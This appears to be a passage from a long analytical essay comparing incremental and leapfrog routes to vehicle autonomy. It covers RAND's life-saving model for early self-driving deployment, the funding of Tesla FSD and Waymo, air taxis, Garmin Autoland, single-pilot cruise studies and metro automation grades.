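The 10% rule saved more lives than the stricter rules in nearly all the futures over 15 years, and in all of them over 30. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) put the gain at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. The passages it quoted from the researchers' main report give higher figures, with hundreds of thousands of lives saved in the short term and, in many cases, more than half a million in the long term.

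The abstract of the RAND report *The Enemy of Good* says that waiting could at best save about as many lives as early release. Even that would require the cars to improve quickly without wide deployment, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband ran the self-driving company Nuro and had worked on Google's self-driving project. It said this had not influenced the research.

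### A small example

Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year if they did all the driving. After release, autonomous cars take over another 2% of the country's miles each year, which matches RAND's 80% after 40 years. Let *a* be their share of the miles, and let *s* be the fraction by which their death rate is below the human one. The deaths they prevent in a year are then

40,000 × *a* × *s*

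One developer might release cars now that are 10% safer than human drivers. That safety advantage could then grow quickly, by 5 percentage points a year up to 90%, or slowly, by 1 point a year. Another developer might wait ten years and release cars that are already 90% safer than human drivers.

| Release | Improvement after release | Deaths prevented in 15 years | Deaths prevented in 30 years |
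|---|---|---|---|
| Now, 10% safer | Fast | 59,000 | 308,000 |
| Now, 10% safer | Slow | 20,000 | 113,000 |
| In ten years, 90% safer | None needed | 11,000 | 151,000 |

If the early cars improve quickly, releasing them early saves twice as many lives over 30 years as waiting. If they improve slowly, early release saves more lives over the first 15 years but fewer over 30, because the early cars are still only 40% safer than human drivers. Early release and waiting save the same number of lives over 30 years if the early cars' safety improves by about 1.5 percentage points a year.

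The slow case needs explaining, because if one developer can reach 90% in ten years without customers, the other should be able to do the same while selling cars. If release has no effect on progress, releasing early cannot do worse than waiting, because it puts more autonomous cars on the road every year and they are just as good. Waiting is better only if early release itself does damage, for example by putting people off the cars, getting them banned or leaving old versions on the road.

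Old versions are a real problem for the incremental route, because owners may keep cars such as Tesla's Hardware 3 models for many years.

In the example, postponing the fast early release by a month leads to about 1,800 more deaths over the 30 years. Hardly any of them occur in the first month, when almost nobody has the car. Most come decades later, because the delay pushes back every later stage of adoption.

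### Which route the model supports

The model covers only cars that drive themselves. *Waiting for perfection in autonomous vehicles may cost lives*, Innovation Toronto's copy of RAND's article, defines "autonomous vehicles" as SAE Levels 3 to 5, which excludes Autopilot and FSD. The model therefore supports starting driverless service as soon as the cars are somewhat better than human drivers, which a leapfrog developer can do as well as any other.

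One way the argument that earlier deployment saves lives could apply to a supervised product is if the product itself prevents crashes. Naumann, Kreuger and colleagues modelled this for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in *Examining the Safety Benefits of Partial Vehicle Automation Technologies* (2023). Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2023) gives their upper estimates for 2021 to 2050 as 37 million crashes, 14 million injuries and 250,000 deaths prevented.

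But driver assistance includes automatic emergency braking, which a carmaker can sell without asking anyone to supervise a car that steers itself. The moral case for FSD depends on what it adds to such features. Tesla's data suggest that it does add something, perhaps reducing serious crashes by as much as half.

The other way is to bring driverless cars sooner, but there is little sign so far that Tesla's billions of supervised miles did so.

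### Releasing a car of unknown safety

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) noted that the RAND work treated a car's safety as perfectly known on the day of release. In practice, nobody could apply the 10% rule to deaths, because showing a 10% improvement would take roughly four times the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock estimated for showing a 20% improvement.

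A hazard that turns up on average once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 million miles of recordings. There may be a great many such hazards, so a widely sold car would keep encountering ones its developer had never seen.

Koopman and Wagner proposed that developers release a car when testing and sound engineering give good reason to expect it to be safe, rather than wait for proof. Developers would then monitor near misses and fix their causes before deaths accumulate. Koopman and Wagner also warned developers against accepting a poor first version on the grounds that updates could fix it later.

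Starting small limits the harm from mistakes. In the example above, a car that its developer believed to be 10% safer but was actually 30% more dangerous would cause 240 extra deaths a year if it drove 2% of the country's miles, and 12 if it drove 0.1%. If the car turns out to be good, few lives are lost by keeping the pilot small, so the case for starting early is much stronger than the case for starting big.

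### A crash that delays everyone

Kalra herself said that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry and so cause the most deaths. She thought the right safety threshold for deployment was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

In the example, if a crash soon after early release led to a ban until year 20, and the cars then returned 90% safer than people, they would prevent only about 40,000 deaths by year 30. If waiting removed the risk of a ban, it would save more lives than early release when the chance of a ban was above 58% with fast improvement, or above 25% if the cars improved by 2 points a year.

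Those thresholds are generous to waiting, since a developer can cause a backlash before it sells anything, as Uber did.

So far, crashes have mostly hurt the company involved. Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber and Cruise crashes reduced public confidence and shut down both programmes, but Waymo carried on. Its fleet grew from about 700 cars in early 2025 to nearly 4,000 in August 2026, despite three recalls since December, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reported that Waymo kept running on other streets even during its motorway pause.

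A crash in Dallas that August began much like Cruise's. A man died after a car hit him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo kept expanding that autumn.

Public opinion is divided. Americans are becoming more open to robotaxis, though many still have concerns (Broderick, 2026). Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards (Ardary, 2026). Britons were the most wary in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. The doctors' letter lists New York, Massachusetts, Washington, Minnesota and the District of Columbia as places that have blocked the cars or are trying to. That opposition delays the cars, though it may have as much to do with drivers' jobs as with crashes.

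### People who did not agree to the risk

Customers choose to use driving software, but some of the risk falls on people who get nothing from it. Elaine Herzberg had not agreed to take part in Uber's test, and pedestrians near a Tesla on FSD have not agreed to share the street with software that the car's owner is supposed to be watching.

Pedestrians have not agreed to the risk of early deployment. Its supporters usually reply that pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, including drunk ones, and that a safer car lowers their risk. This is convincing once there is good evidence that the car is safer. Until then, bystanders face an uncertain risk while the developer collects data and revenue. A government can accept a risk on its residents' behalf by issuing a permit, but the people most affected may still disagree, as San Francisco did over Cruise's expansion.

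A lower average can also hide a shift in risk from one group to another. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that society might reject cars that saved people in vehicles but killed more cyclists, even if total deaths fell. Waymo's record shows no sign of this. The doctors cite 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 85% fewer involving cyclists, both from Waymo's own data.

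Robotaxis also cause some new kinds of harm, though. In November 2025, a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on a teenage passenger's foot and stayed there until emergency crews lifted the car, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. A human driver would have heard him screaming and moved the car.

Crash rates also leave out delays to emergency responses. A Waymo got in the way of medics responding to a mass shooting in Austin, though an official told Axios that it had no significant effect on patient care (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarised a CNN investigation that found other disruptions to emergency services, as well as close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

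In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), the head of the state safety officials' association answered that the cars should be judged by data from millions of miles instead of "a single viral video". That is a good reason not to ban them, because a ban would lead to more crash victims, even if nobody could identify which ones the cars would have spared. It doesn't excuse a developer that is slow to fix a known fault.

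### What the evidence from 2025 and 2026 has tested

There is now good evidence that Waymo's driverless cars are safer than human drivers, at least for crashes and injuries. There is still too little mileage to settle the question for deaths or for other companies.

Kalra and Groves's belief that developers must deploy widely to learn enough for large safety gains looks weaker. The study the doctors cite found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths over 56.7 million driverless miles. That is roughly one fifty-thousandth of the 3 trillion or so miles Americans drive each year. Waymo had to put driverless cars into public service to get that far, but only on a small scale. The more direct argument for wide deployment, that each mile driven by a safer car prevents some harm, still stands.

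Adoption has been far slower than in RAND's early-release scenario. At its pace in the spring of 2026, Waymo would drive about 200 million miles a year. Nationally, about two people die for every 200 million miles that humans drive, so even a flawless Waymo fleet would save only about two lives a year at that pace.

A simulation in *JAMA Surgery* suggests that the number of injuries driverless cars prevent depends heavily on how much they drive. If they covered 1% of American mileage and halved the risk of injury, they would prevent more than 67,000 injuries by 2035, according to Scimex's *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries*. If they covered 10% and cut the risk by 80%, they would prevent over a million, but one of the researchers said in Temerty Medicine's *Toronto researchers explore whether fully automated vehicles could reduce traffic injuries* that the higher figure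 would take a "monumental effort". Even 1% is about 150 times what Waymo was driving that spring, so the number of lives lost to delay now depends less on when a developer first releases its cars than on how fast it can pay for more of them.

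## Paying for autonomy: product revenue or investors' capital

FSD subscriptions bring Tesla about $1 billion a year, less than a tenth of what it spends on research. Waymo, which has raised more than $27 billion, probably earns less than that from fares. Neither company's autonomous product earned enough to pay for its development, so Tesla relied on car sales and Waymo relied on Alphabet, which makes most of its money from advertising.

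### What FSD earns

Tesla reported 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions for the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier. If all those customers paid $99 a month, Tesla would receive $2.07 billion a year. But the count includes people who bought FSD outright, some of them years ago, and now pay nothing. Tesla takes this definition of an active subscription from Musk's 2025 pay award, which uses the subscription count as one of its measures.

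Just over half of the 1.74 million pay monthly, according to Stumpf's *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*. The earlier splits in the table come from Electrek's *Tesla discloses ‘FSD subscriber’ count for the first time* and Tesla's July earnings call (2026).

| Date | Active FSD customers | Paid once | Pay monthly | Yearly income from monthly payers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.10 million | 770,000 | 330,000 | $390 million |
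| June 2026 | 1.48 million | 814,000 | 666,000 | $790 million |
| September 2026 | 1.74 million | 865,000 | 875,000 | $1.04 billion |

The last column is an estimate that assumes everyone pays the American price and nobody cancels. Tesla has not published how many subscribers cancel.

One-time payments add to this income. Tesla gained about 95,000 outright buyers of FSD in the nine months to September. At $8,000 each, a recent American price, they would have paid about $760 million, equivalent to about $1 billion a year. Total FSD income would then be about $2 billion a year, close to the figure from the naive multiplication. But Tesla has stopped selling FSD outright in most markets, so the one-time payments should dwindle.

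Tesla spent $2.76 billion on research in the third quarter, 69% more than a year earlier, 苏 reported. At September's rate, monthly FSD subscriptions brought in about $260 million a quarter, or 9% of that spending. Including one-time payments raises the share to about 18%. The research budget also covers the Optimus humanoid robot, an electric lorry and preparations for building the Cybercab, and Tesla does not say how much goes to autonomy. If autonomy takes less than about a fifth of the budget, FSD revenue now covers its development. It is unlikely to have done so for long, because monthly subscription income was less than half as large at the end of 2025.

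The rest came from profits on Tesla's other sales. Third-quarter revenue was flat at $28.05 billion and operating income fell by 56%, according to *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026). Research spending rose by about $1.1 billion over the same year, more than the fall in operating income.

### What Waymo has raised

Alphabet put at least $1.1 billion into the project before making Waymo a separate company, and Asplund puts Waymo's total funding at more than $27 billion. The latest round, in February 2026, raised $16 billion, $13 billion of it from Alphabet. Outside investors have therefore provided at most about half of the total, and probably much less, because Alphabet also took part in earlier rounds.

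*Waymo* (2026), a statement by Kleiner Perkins, one of the company's outside investors, says that Waymo was "no longer about proving a concept". Proving the concept had taken more than a decade, and Google and its parent funded the work for much of that time.

Waymo does not publish its revenue or its losses, so the figures below are estimates, apart from Alphabet's reported loss.

| Measure | Amount | Basis |
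|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue, end of 2024 | $125 million | Asplund's estimate |
| Yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $284 million | Asplund's estimate |
| Yearly revenue, February 2026 | $355 million | Asplund's estimate |
| Yearly revenue, April 2026 | $520 million | 500,000 paid rides a week at about $20 |
| Operating loss, 2024 | Most of $4.4 billion, perhaps | Alphabet's loss on all its experimental businesses, including Waymo |

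The February round was worth about 45 years of revenue at that month's rate, so investors were plainly paying for growth. Asplund estimates that Waymo keeps 63% of its San Francisco revenue after the direct costs of the rides. If it kept the same share in every city, then at April's ride volume it would have about $330 million a year left for engineers, computing and new cities, which is far too little.

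Investors' money let Waymo forgo revenue, including anything it might have earned from the motorway product it dropped after the 2013 employee trial. Waymo can also change its equipment without owing customers an upgrade. Asplund, for example, expects it to move from converted Jaguars costing about $150,000 each to purpose-built vehicles costing less than $50,000.

### When the backers leave

Argo AI relied on funding from Ford and Volkswagen while it developed driverless technology for both companies. Its valuation peaked at $7.25 billion in 2020. In May 2022, it took the safety drivers out of test cars in Miami and Austin. That October, before Argo had opened a driverless service to the public, Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it and the company closed.

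Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, saying that Argo had been unable to attract new investors and that Ford would spend its own money on driver assistance instead. Asplund blames such withdrawals on the pandemic and the growing cost of waiting for autonomy. The pandemic is a poor explanation for Argo, whose valuation peaked in the pandemic's first year. The cost of waiting is a better one, because Ford's management had concluded that profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off.

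Ford had plenty of revenue from cars, as Tesla did, so having a product to sell doesn't guarantee that a company will keep funding autonomy. But Ford's customers did not buy its cars because of Argo, so Ford could close the programme without losing sales or owing refunds. GM was in a similar position when it gave up on Cruise's robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion. Tesla would find it much harder to stop because it has told buyers for a decade that autonomy is coming. Abandoning it would hurt car sales and strengthen the claims of everyone who paid in advance.

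Waymo still faces this risk, since a single company supplied most of its last funding round. It is better protected than Argo was because it has a working service that other investors could value.

### Costs that arrive years later

Selling early brings in revenue at the start, but some of the costs come much later. The crash that led to the $243 million verdict happened in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. The driver of a Tesla on Autopilot bent down to find his phone, and the car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

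The case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, reached a jury in 2025. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's marketing had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much, and that Tesla let them use it on roads it wasn't designed for.

The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was a third, or about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which make up more than four-fifths of the total the company owes. If Tesla loses its appeal, this one crash will have cost it nearly as much as its monthly FSD subscribers now pay in a quarter.

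Waymo also has to pay for crashes that its cars cause, and it has no customer at the wheel to share the blame. But unlike Tesla, it has never sold anyone a promise about future software. *Revenue Recognition*, a note to Tesla's accounts, shows some of what Tesla still owes. By the end of 2025, the company had taken $3.87 billion for features and services it had yet to deliver, including FSD, internet connectivity, free charging and software updates. It cannot yet count that money as revenue.

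The owners of Hardware 3 cars, which Musk has admitted cannot drive unsupervised, have the clearest claim. Teslarati reported that Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, promised them in October 2025, "We will definitely take care of you guys." Lambert noted that a year later Tesla still had not said whether the owners would get free upgrades.

Tesla has not published how many of these owners bought FSD outright, so any estimate of the cost is rough. If 400,000 did, a little under half of all outright buyers, new equipment at $2,000 a car would cost $800 million, and refunds of $8,000 each would cost $3.2 billion. Tesla could afford either from its cash and investments of about $45 billion, but the refunds would equal three years of income from monthly subscribers. The pressure on Tesla will probably grow when newer customer cars start driving unsupervised, because Hardware 3 owners will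 then see what they paid for and did not get.

These obligations also affect what Tesla's engineers work on. They had to fit the newer software onto an old computer as FSD v14 lite, work that does little to make a robotaxi safer. The switch to monthly payments should reduce the problem. A subscriber pays for what the car can do this month and can cancel if the next version disappoints, so Tesla has less reason to promise what the car will do in five years.

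### What Tesla's customers paid for

Tesla may have earned more from the cars FSD helped sell than from FSD subscriptions. Musk said in July that many people were in effect buying FSD "with a car attached", and by the third quarter more than 75% of new Teslas delivered in North America came with a subscription. Tesla also had its largest order backlog in four years and credited FSD for much of the demand.

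That evidence is weaker than it looks. A buyer who subscribes might have bought the car anyway, and a shortage of battery packs was limiting production, which lengthens a backlog even if demand stays the same. Deliveries fell 2% from a year earlier, but American buyers had rushed to use an expiring $7,500 tax credit in that earlier quarter, as Fortune (2025) reported, so the drop isn't good evidence against FSD either.

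Even a modest effect on sales would matter, though. Tesla earned a gross profit of about $7,600 per car in the third quarter, excluding the regulatory credits it sells to other carmakers. If FSD was the deciding reason for one sale in 14, the gross profit on those cars equaled what subscribers paid in monthly fees.

The effect on the share price is easier to see. Tesla's shares rose by 33% in September 2025, after weak car sales in the first half of the year, and an analyst told clients that astute investors were looking ahead to robotaxis and humanoid robots. The rise added $402 billion to Tesla's market value, about 15 times what Waymo has raised in its history. Some of that increase was for robots rather than cars, and it pays for research only if Tesla sells shares or uses them to pay staff. A high share price makes both easier, and it gives management a strong reason to keep announcing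 that autonomy is close.

Investors can also become impatient with a company that has revenue. In July, Tesla's shares fell 4.1% in after-hours trading when the company reported its results and forecast capital spending of more than $25 billion for the year, according to PBS. By October, the company had lowered the forecast to about $20 billion.

Tesla's customers paid for a large part of its autonomy programme, mostly through the price of the car. If the cameras and computer cost about $2,000 a car, as Miller estimated for 2019, then the roughly 7 million cars in Asplund's count carry some $14 billion of equipment, about half of Waymo's total funding. Owners also supervised the software without pay. Until 2026, FSD fees added only a small amount and probably helped the share price more than the research budget.

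Musk expects Tesla to own and operate the vast majority of its driverless Cybercabs, so it will have to pay for most of the fleet itself, as Waymo does. Tesla expects to fund this year's investment mainly from its operating cash flow, but it has also arranged to borrow up to $30 billion, more than Waymo raised in its first 17 years, for robotaxis, robots, chips and other projects.

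## Aviation: pilots first or no pilot at all

Airliners have been able to land themselves since the 1960s, but they still carry two pilots. Developers of electric air taxis have split much as Tesla and Waymo did. Joby and Archer chose to start with a pilot on board, while Wisk designed its aircraft without one. By December 2026 none of the three had a certified air taxi in the United States. Garmin's Autoland can land a small aircraft without a pilot's help, but only in an emergency.

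### The jobs that automation removed

The first autopilots, which date from before the First World War, kept an aircraft level. On 10 June 1965, a British Hawker Siddeley Trident airliner landing at London Heathrow made the first automatic touchdown on a scheduled passenger flight. In a typical automatic landing, the aircraft follows two radio beams from the runway, one for direction and one for the angle of descent. Just above the ground, the system raises the nose and closes the throttles.

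The pilots decide when to use the system, lower the wheels and flaps, and stand ready to abort. The system works only on suitably equipped runways and within limits on wind, so it has an operating domain, like a driverless taxi. Pilots use it mainly in fog and make most landings by hand.

Incremental improvements in technology shrank the cockpit crew. A long-haul airliner of the early 1950s could have five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios, navigation computers and engine monitoring made the last three unnecessary, and by the 1980s manufacturers were selling large airliners designed for two pilots. Each of the lost jobs was a defined task that a machine could take over completely. The pilots' job is harder to automate because it includes dealing with whatever the machines can't.

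In January 2009, for example, geese disabled both engines of an Airbus A320 just after it left New York. The captain landed on the Hudson River while the first officer tried to restart the engines, and all 155 people on board survived.

Certification makes this fallback hard to replace. Regulators expect any failure that would destroy a large airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by flying would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, according to the 3/*n* rule, or more than 800 years for a thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day. Manufacturers therefore rely on analysis, combining the failure rates of independent backups, as Mobileye does with its two sensor channels.

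In that analysis, engineers can assume that pilots will handle many failures. An autopilot that switches itself off is only a nuisance when a pilot can take over. The same failure could be fatal on a pilotless aircraft, so its autopilot would have to be far more reliable. The analysis also covers only failures that engineers have thought of. Pilots can respond to events that nobody anticipated, although some accidents have happened because crews misunderstood their automation.

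### Joby, Archer and Wisk

An airliner spreads its pilots' pay over 150 or more passengers, while an air taxi carries only about four. Joby's aircraft and Archer's Midnight each seat a pilot and four passengers. Giving the pilot's seat to a passenger would raise capacity by a quarter and save the pilot's wage. All three companies' aircraft are eVTOLs, which use electric motors to take off vertically and then fly forward on wings.

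Joby and Archer expected a piloted aircraft to reach the market sooner, because regulators and air traffic controllers already know how to deal with pilots. Both planned to add autonomy later, and Joby bought the autonomy business of the start-up Xwing in 2024. Wisk reasoned that air taxis would need autonomy to become cheap and widespread, so certifying a piloted version first would be a detour.

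Wisk still needs people on the ground. In July 2026, *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) described a simulation in which one person supervised three aircraft on routes around San Francisco Bay. At that ratio, Wisk would reduce the number of pilots needed by two-thirds at most, and each supervisor would have to oversee many more aircraft for it to get the full benefit of removing pilots. By comparison, Waymo had about one remote assistance agent on duty for every 43 cars in February.

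| | Joby | Archer | Wisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge of the flight | Pilot on board | Pilot on board | Supervisor on the ground |
| Main corporate backer | Toyota, which has committed nearly $900 million | Boeing, the largest shareholder since December 2026 | Boeing, which invested $450 million in 2022 alone |
| Flight tests | Piloted change from hovering to winged flight in 2025 | Piloted flights in California, but no piloted change to winged flight by early November 2026 | First flight of its current model in December 2025 |
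| US certification in late 2026 | In progress | In progress | In progress |

The pilot-first companies have also been late. In July 2026, Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year-End* reported that Joby had "a finite amount of work" left before it could begin the test flights that count towards certification. By November, both Joby and Archer had moved their first passenger flights to 2027 (Ryan, 2026, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*).

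Archer flew a piloted Midnight between two Californian airports in August, but its chief executive was still promising a piloted transition from hovering to winged flight by the end of the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation CEO sets year-end target for piloted transition flight* (2026). That transition is among the hardest parts of developing an eVTOL, and having a pilot on board makes little difference to the difficulty. Much of the delay therefore comes from building a new kind of aircraft, so air taxis are a poor test of which route to autonomy is quicker.

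Wisk is further behind. The first flight of its Generation 6 aircraft consisted of a vertical take-off, a hover and some stabilised manoeuvres, according to Australian Flying's *Wisk Completes First Flight of Generation 6 Autonomous eVTOL* (2026). In November 2026 the company opened a landing pad in Hollister, California, to test landings without GPS and navigation in poor visibility. *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit* (Popa, 2026) describes a suit alleging that Wisk cut software testing required by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to meet a deadline, then fired the manager who reported it internally. If the allegation is true, skipping a piloted product did not protect Wisk from commercial pressure.

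On 1 December 2026 Archer bought Wisk from Boeing, together with the drone maker Insitu and the airspace software company SkyGrid. According to AIN's *Archer Completes Acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid* (2026), Boeing received shares worth about $545 million that day, down from $972 million when the deal was announced in August. It also received warrants to buy more shares at well above the market price. Insitu is profitable and has revenue of more than $200 million a year, so it probably accounted for much of the purchase price. Boeing may well have recovered less than it put into Wisk.

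The sale is weak evidence against designing aircraft to fly without a pilot, because Archer hasn't carried a paying passenger in Midnight either. But it shows that a leapfrog developer depends on its backer's willingness to keep funding it, as Argo did. Boeing hasn't given up on autonomous flight. It keeps access to Wisk's autonomy technology for its own aircraft, and a former Wisk chief executive now represents Boeing on Archer's board.

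Archer started with piloted aircraft but now owns the most prominent American attempt to fly without pilots. It expects the technology to speed up development of Midnight and two uncrewed aircraft. It says the three businesses bring nearly 2 million autonomous flight hours. Most of those hours probably come from Insitu's military drones, which carry no people, so this is little evidence that an air taxi is safe.

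### Garmin Autoland: full autonomy for emergencies

Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, automated the entire landing with Autoland but restricted when the system can be used. Autoland was first certified in May 2020, and more than 2,500 aircraft had it by October 2026, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026).

A pilot or passenger can start Emergency Autoland by pressing a button. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes two other triggers. If the aircraft is flying erratically, the system steadies it and checks whether the pilot responds. If the cabin loses pressure, an emergency mode first takes the aircraft down to thicker air, and then the system checks for a response. In both cases, Autoland takes over if nobody responds.

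Autoland then sends a distress code and a spoken mayday, and pauses for 25 seconds so that controllers can move other traffic. It compares airports by weather, wind, runway length, terrain and fuel, which takes no more than 0.8 seconds, according to Twin & Turbine's *Garmin Autoland*. It announces the runway and arrival time by radio, tells the passengers what is about to happen, and steers around known terrain and bad weather. If the aircraft arrives too high, it circles down. Autoland lowers the flaps and wheels, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. The aircraft stays on the runway, and Autoland keeps warning other pilots that it is there.

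Autoland cannot see and avoid other aircraft, follow controllers' instructions or check whether a runway is closed. If it loses GPS, it flies straight ahead until the signal returns. These limits would rule it out for ordinary flights, since controllers cannot keep other aircraft away from every flight. But when the only pilot is unconscious, the likely alternative is a crash. Even if Autoland failed in one of every ten such emergencies, it would save the other nine flights. The main thing to prevent is a needless takeover, so Autoland checks whether the pilot responds and lets a pilot switch it off.

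Garmin Autoland handled its first real emergency on 20 December 2025. A King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). It chose an airport near Denver, announced that the pilot was incapacitated, although both pilots were conscious, and landed safely. The operator said the pilots had left Autoland on because of cloud, ice, mountains and the unexplained loss of pressure, and had been ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

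King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reported Garmin's confirmation that this was the first start-to-finish use in a real emergency. But the landing was supervised, so it didn't test what would happen if nobody could step in. One success is also very little evidence of reliability, because a system that works only once in 20 attempts has a 5% chance of passing a single test. Garmin's own testing is better evidence, since it had completed 800 flights in one aircraft model by spring 2019.

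Because Autoland is only for emergencies, Garmin can sell it without asking pilots to watch it on every flight. But emergency-only use provides almost no data from customers. In October 2026, more than six years after certification, Daleo still counted only one real activation, so Garmin cannot learn from use as Tesla does. Autoland also avoids tasks that a pilotless air taxi would face every day, such as fitting in with other traffic.

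### One pilot awake during cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a smaller reduction for airliners, in which one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other sleeps. This could let airlines use fewer pilots on long flights. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, commissioned a study of whether the arrangement would be as safe as having both pilots in the cockpit.

*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on a survey of pilots and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. The tests used 150-minute shifts, including time for the second pilot to wake up and be briefed. The workload was comfortable, but the pilots flying alone were bored, and 80% of crews reported high fatigue. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

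Pilots aged 55 to 65 have about a one-in-a-million chance of sudden, complete incapacitation, presumably per flight hour. That is a thousand times the rate allowed for a failure that would destroy the aircraft, so the aircraft has to survive a pilot's incapacitation. When there are two pilots, the other one notices and takes over. In an older simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no monitoring equipment that could match a second pilot, who can see that someone is sweating or making odd decisions and ask what is wrong.

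The sleeping pilot is also a slow backup, because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. If an aircraft suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully, and the sleeper would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask in that time. Toilet breaks are another difficulty, since healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them and the shift lasts 150 minutes.

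In one experiment that favoured the proposal, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just ended a period with one pilot resting. But the experiment was small, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. In another test, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned, and nobody had found a substitute for this cross-checking.

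EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This is weaker than finding the idea dangerous. The researchers could not judge how well some of the systems meant to support a lone pilot would work, because manufacturers had not given them the details. But the burden of proof was on the manufacturers, and they had not met it. EASA had already postponed its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

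### When the regulator chooses the route

EASA now wants evidence that new cockpit technology helps on ordinary two-pilot flights before it considers removing one of the pilots. That makes the incremental route compulsory for European airliners. With a second pilot on board, it will often be unclear what the technology would have done alone, as with supervised miles in cars.

Two-pilot flights can test a system that detects drowsiness far more thoroughly than one that detects sudden incapacitation, because drowsiness is much more common. At the incapacitation rate for older pilots, a thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would have at most about seven cases a year. False alarms would show up quickly, but it would take many years to learn how many real cases the system missed.

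Waiting does less harm in aviation than in RAND's model of road deaths, because airline crashes kill far fewer people. The proposal for cruise flight is also meant only to match today's safety, so delaying it mainly costs airlines money.

American rules allow air taxi companies to start with or without a pilot, but remove much of the benefit of starting with one. Tesla could sell driver assistance without prior federal approval and use the income and data to improve it. Joby and Archer must certify their aircraft before they can sell a regular service, so, like Wisk, they have needed years of investors' money. Archer expected revenue of $5 million to $6 million and an adjusted loss of at least $185 million in the last quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Archer Plans Piloted Midnight Flights in Los Angeles After FAA Approval* (2026).

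China's regulator, by contrast, certified a pilotless air taxi in October 2023. The EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft from the Chinese company EHang, flies preset routes under supervision from the ground. A pilotless air taxi can therefore be certified before a piloted one if the regulator is willing to assess an aircraft with no pilot on board and the operating domain is small enough.

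## Rail and warehouses: changing the surroundings to suit the machine

Railway and warehouse operators can rebuild the place where their machines work, which developers of cars and air taxis mostly cannot. Several cities opened driverless metro lines decades before Waymo carried a passenger, because they could keep people off the track. Amazon automated its warehouses one task at a time. The American supermarket chain Kroger bought whole automated centres instead, and later closed three of them, probably because they handled too few orders to cover their cost.

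### Four grades of train automation

RATP's *Vous faciliter la ville avec le métro automatique* (2026), a brochure from the company that runs the Paris metro, sets out the usual four grades of train automation. At grade 1, a driver controls the train while equipment checks the driving. At grade 2, the train drives itself between stations, but a driver works the doors, gives the command to depart, watches the track and deals with anything unexpected. At grade 3, an attendant who doesn't drive handles the doors and emergencies. At grade 4, no staff are on board, and a control centre supervises remotely.

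London's Victoria line opened with grade 2 automation in 1968. The operator closes the doors and presses two buttons, and the train accelerates, responds to the signals and stops at the next platform. The line still has an operator in the cab 58 years later. Paris did much the same on its older lines. By 1979, 90% of its network ran on autopilot with staff on board, and RATP expects ten lines to still be at grade 2 in 2035.

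Trains still needed drivers after decades at grade 2, because the remaining jobs, such as noticing a person on the track or a coat caught in a door, had little to do with driving. Smoother braking did not help with them.

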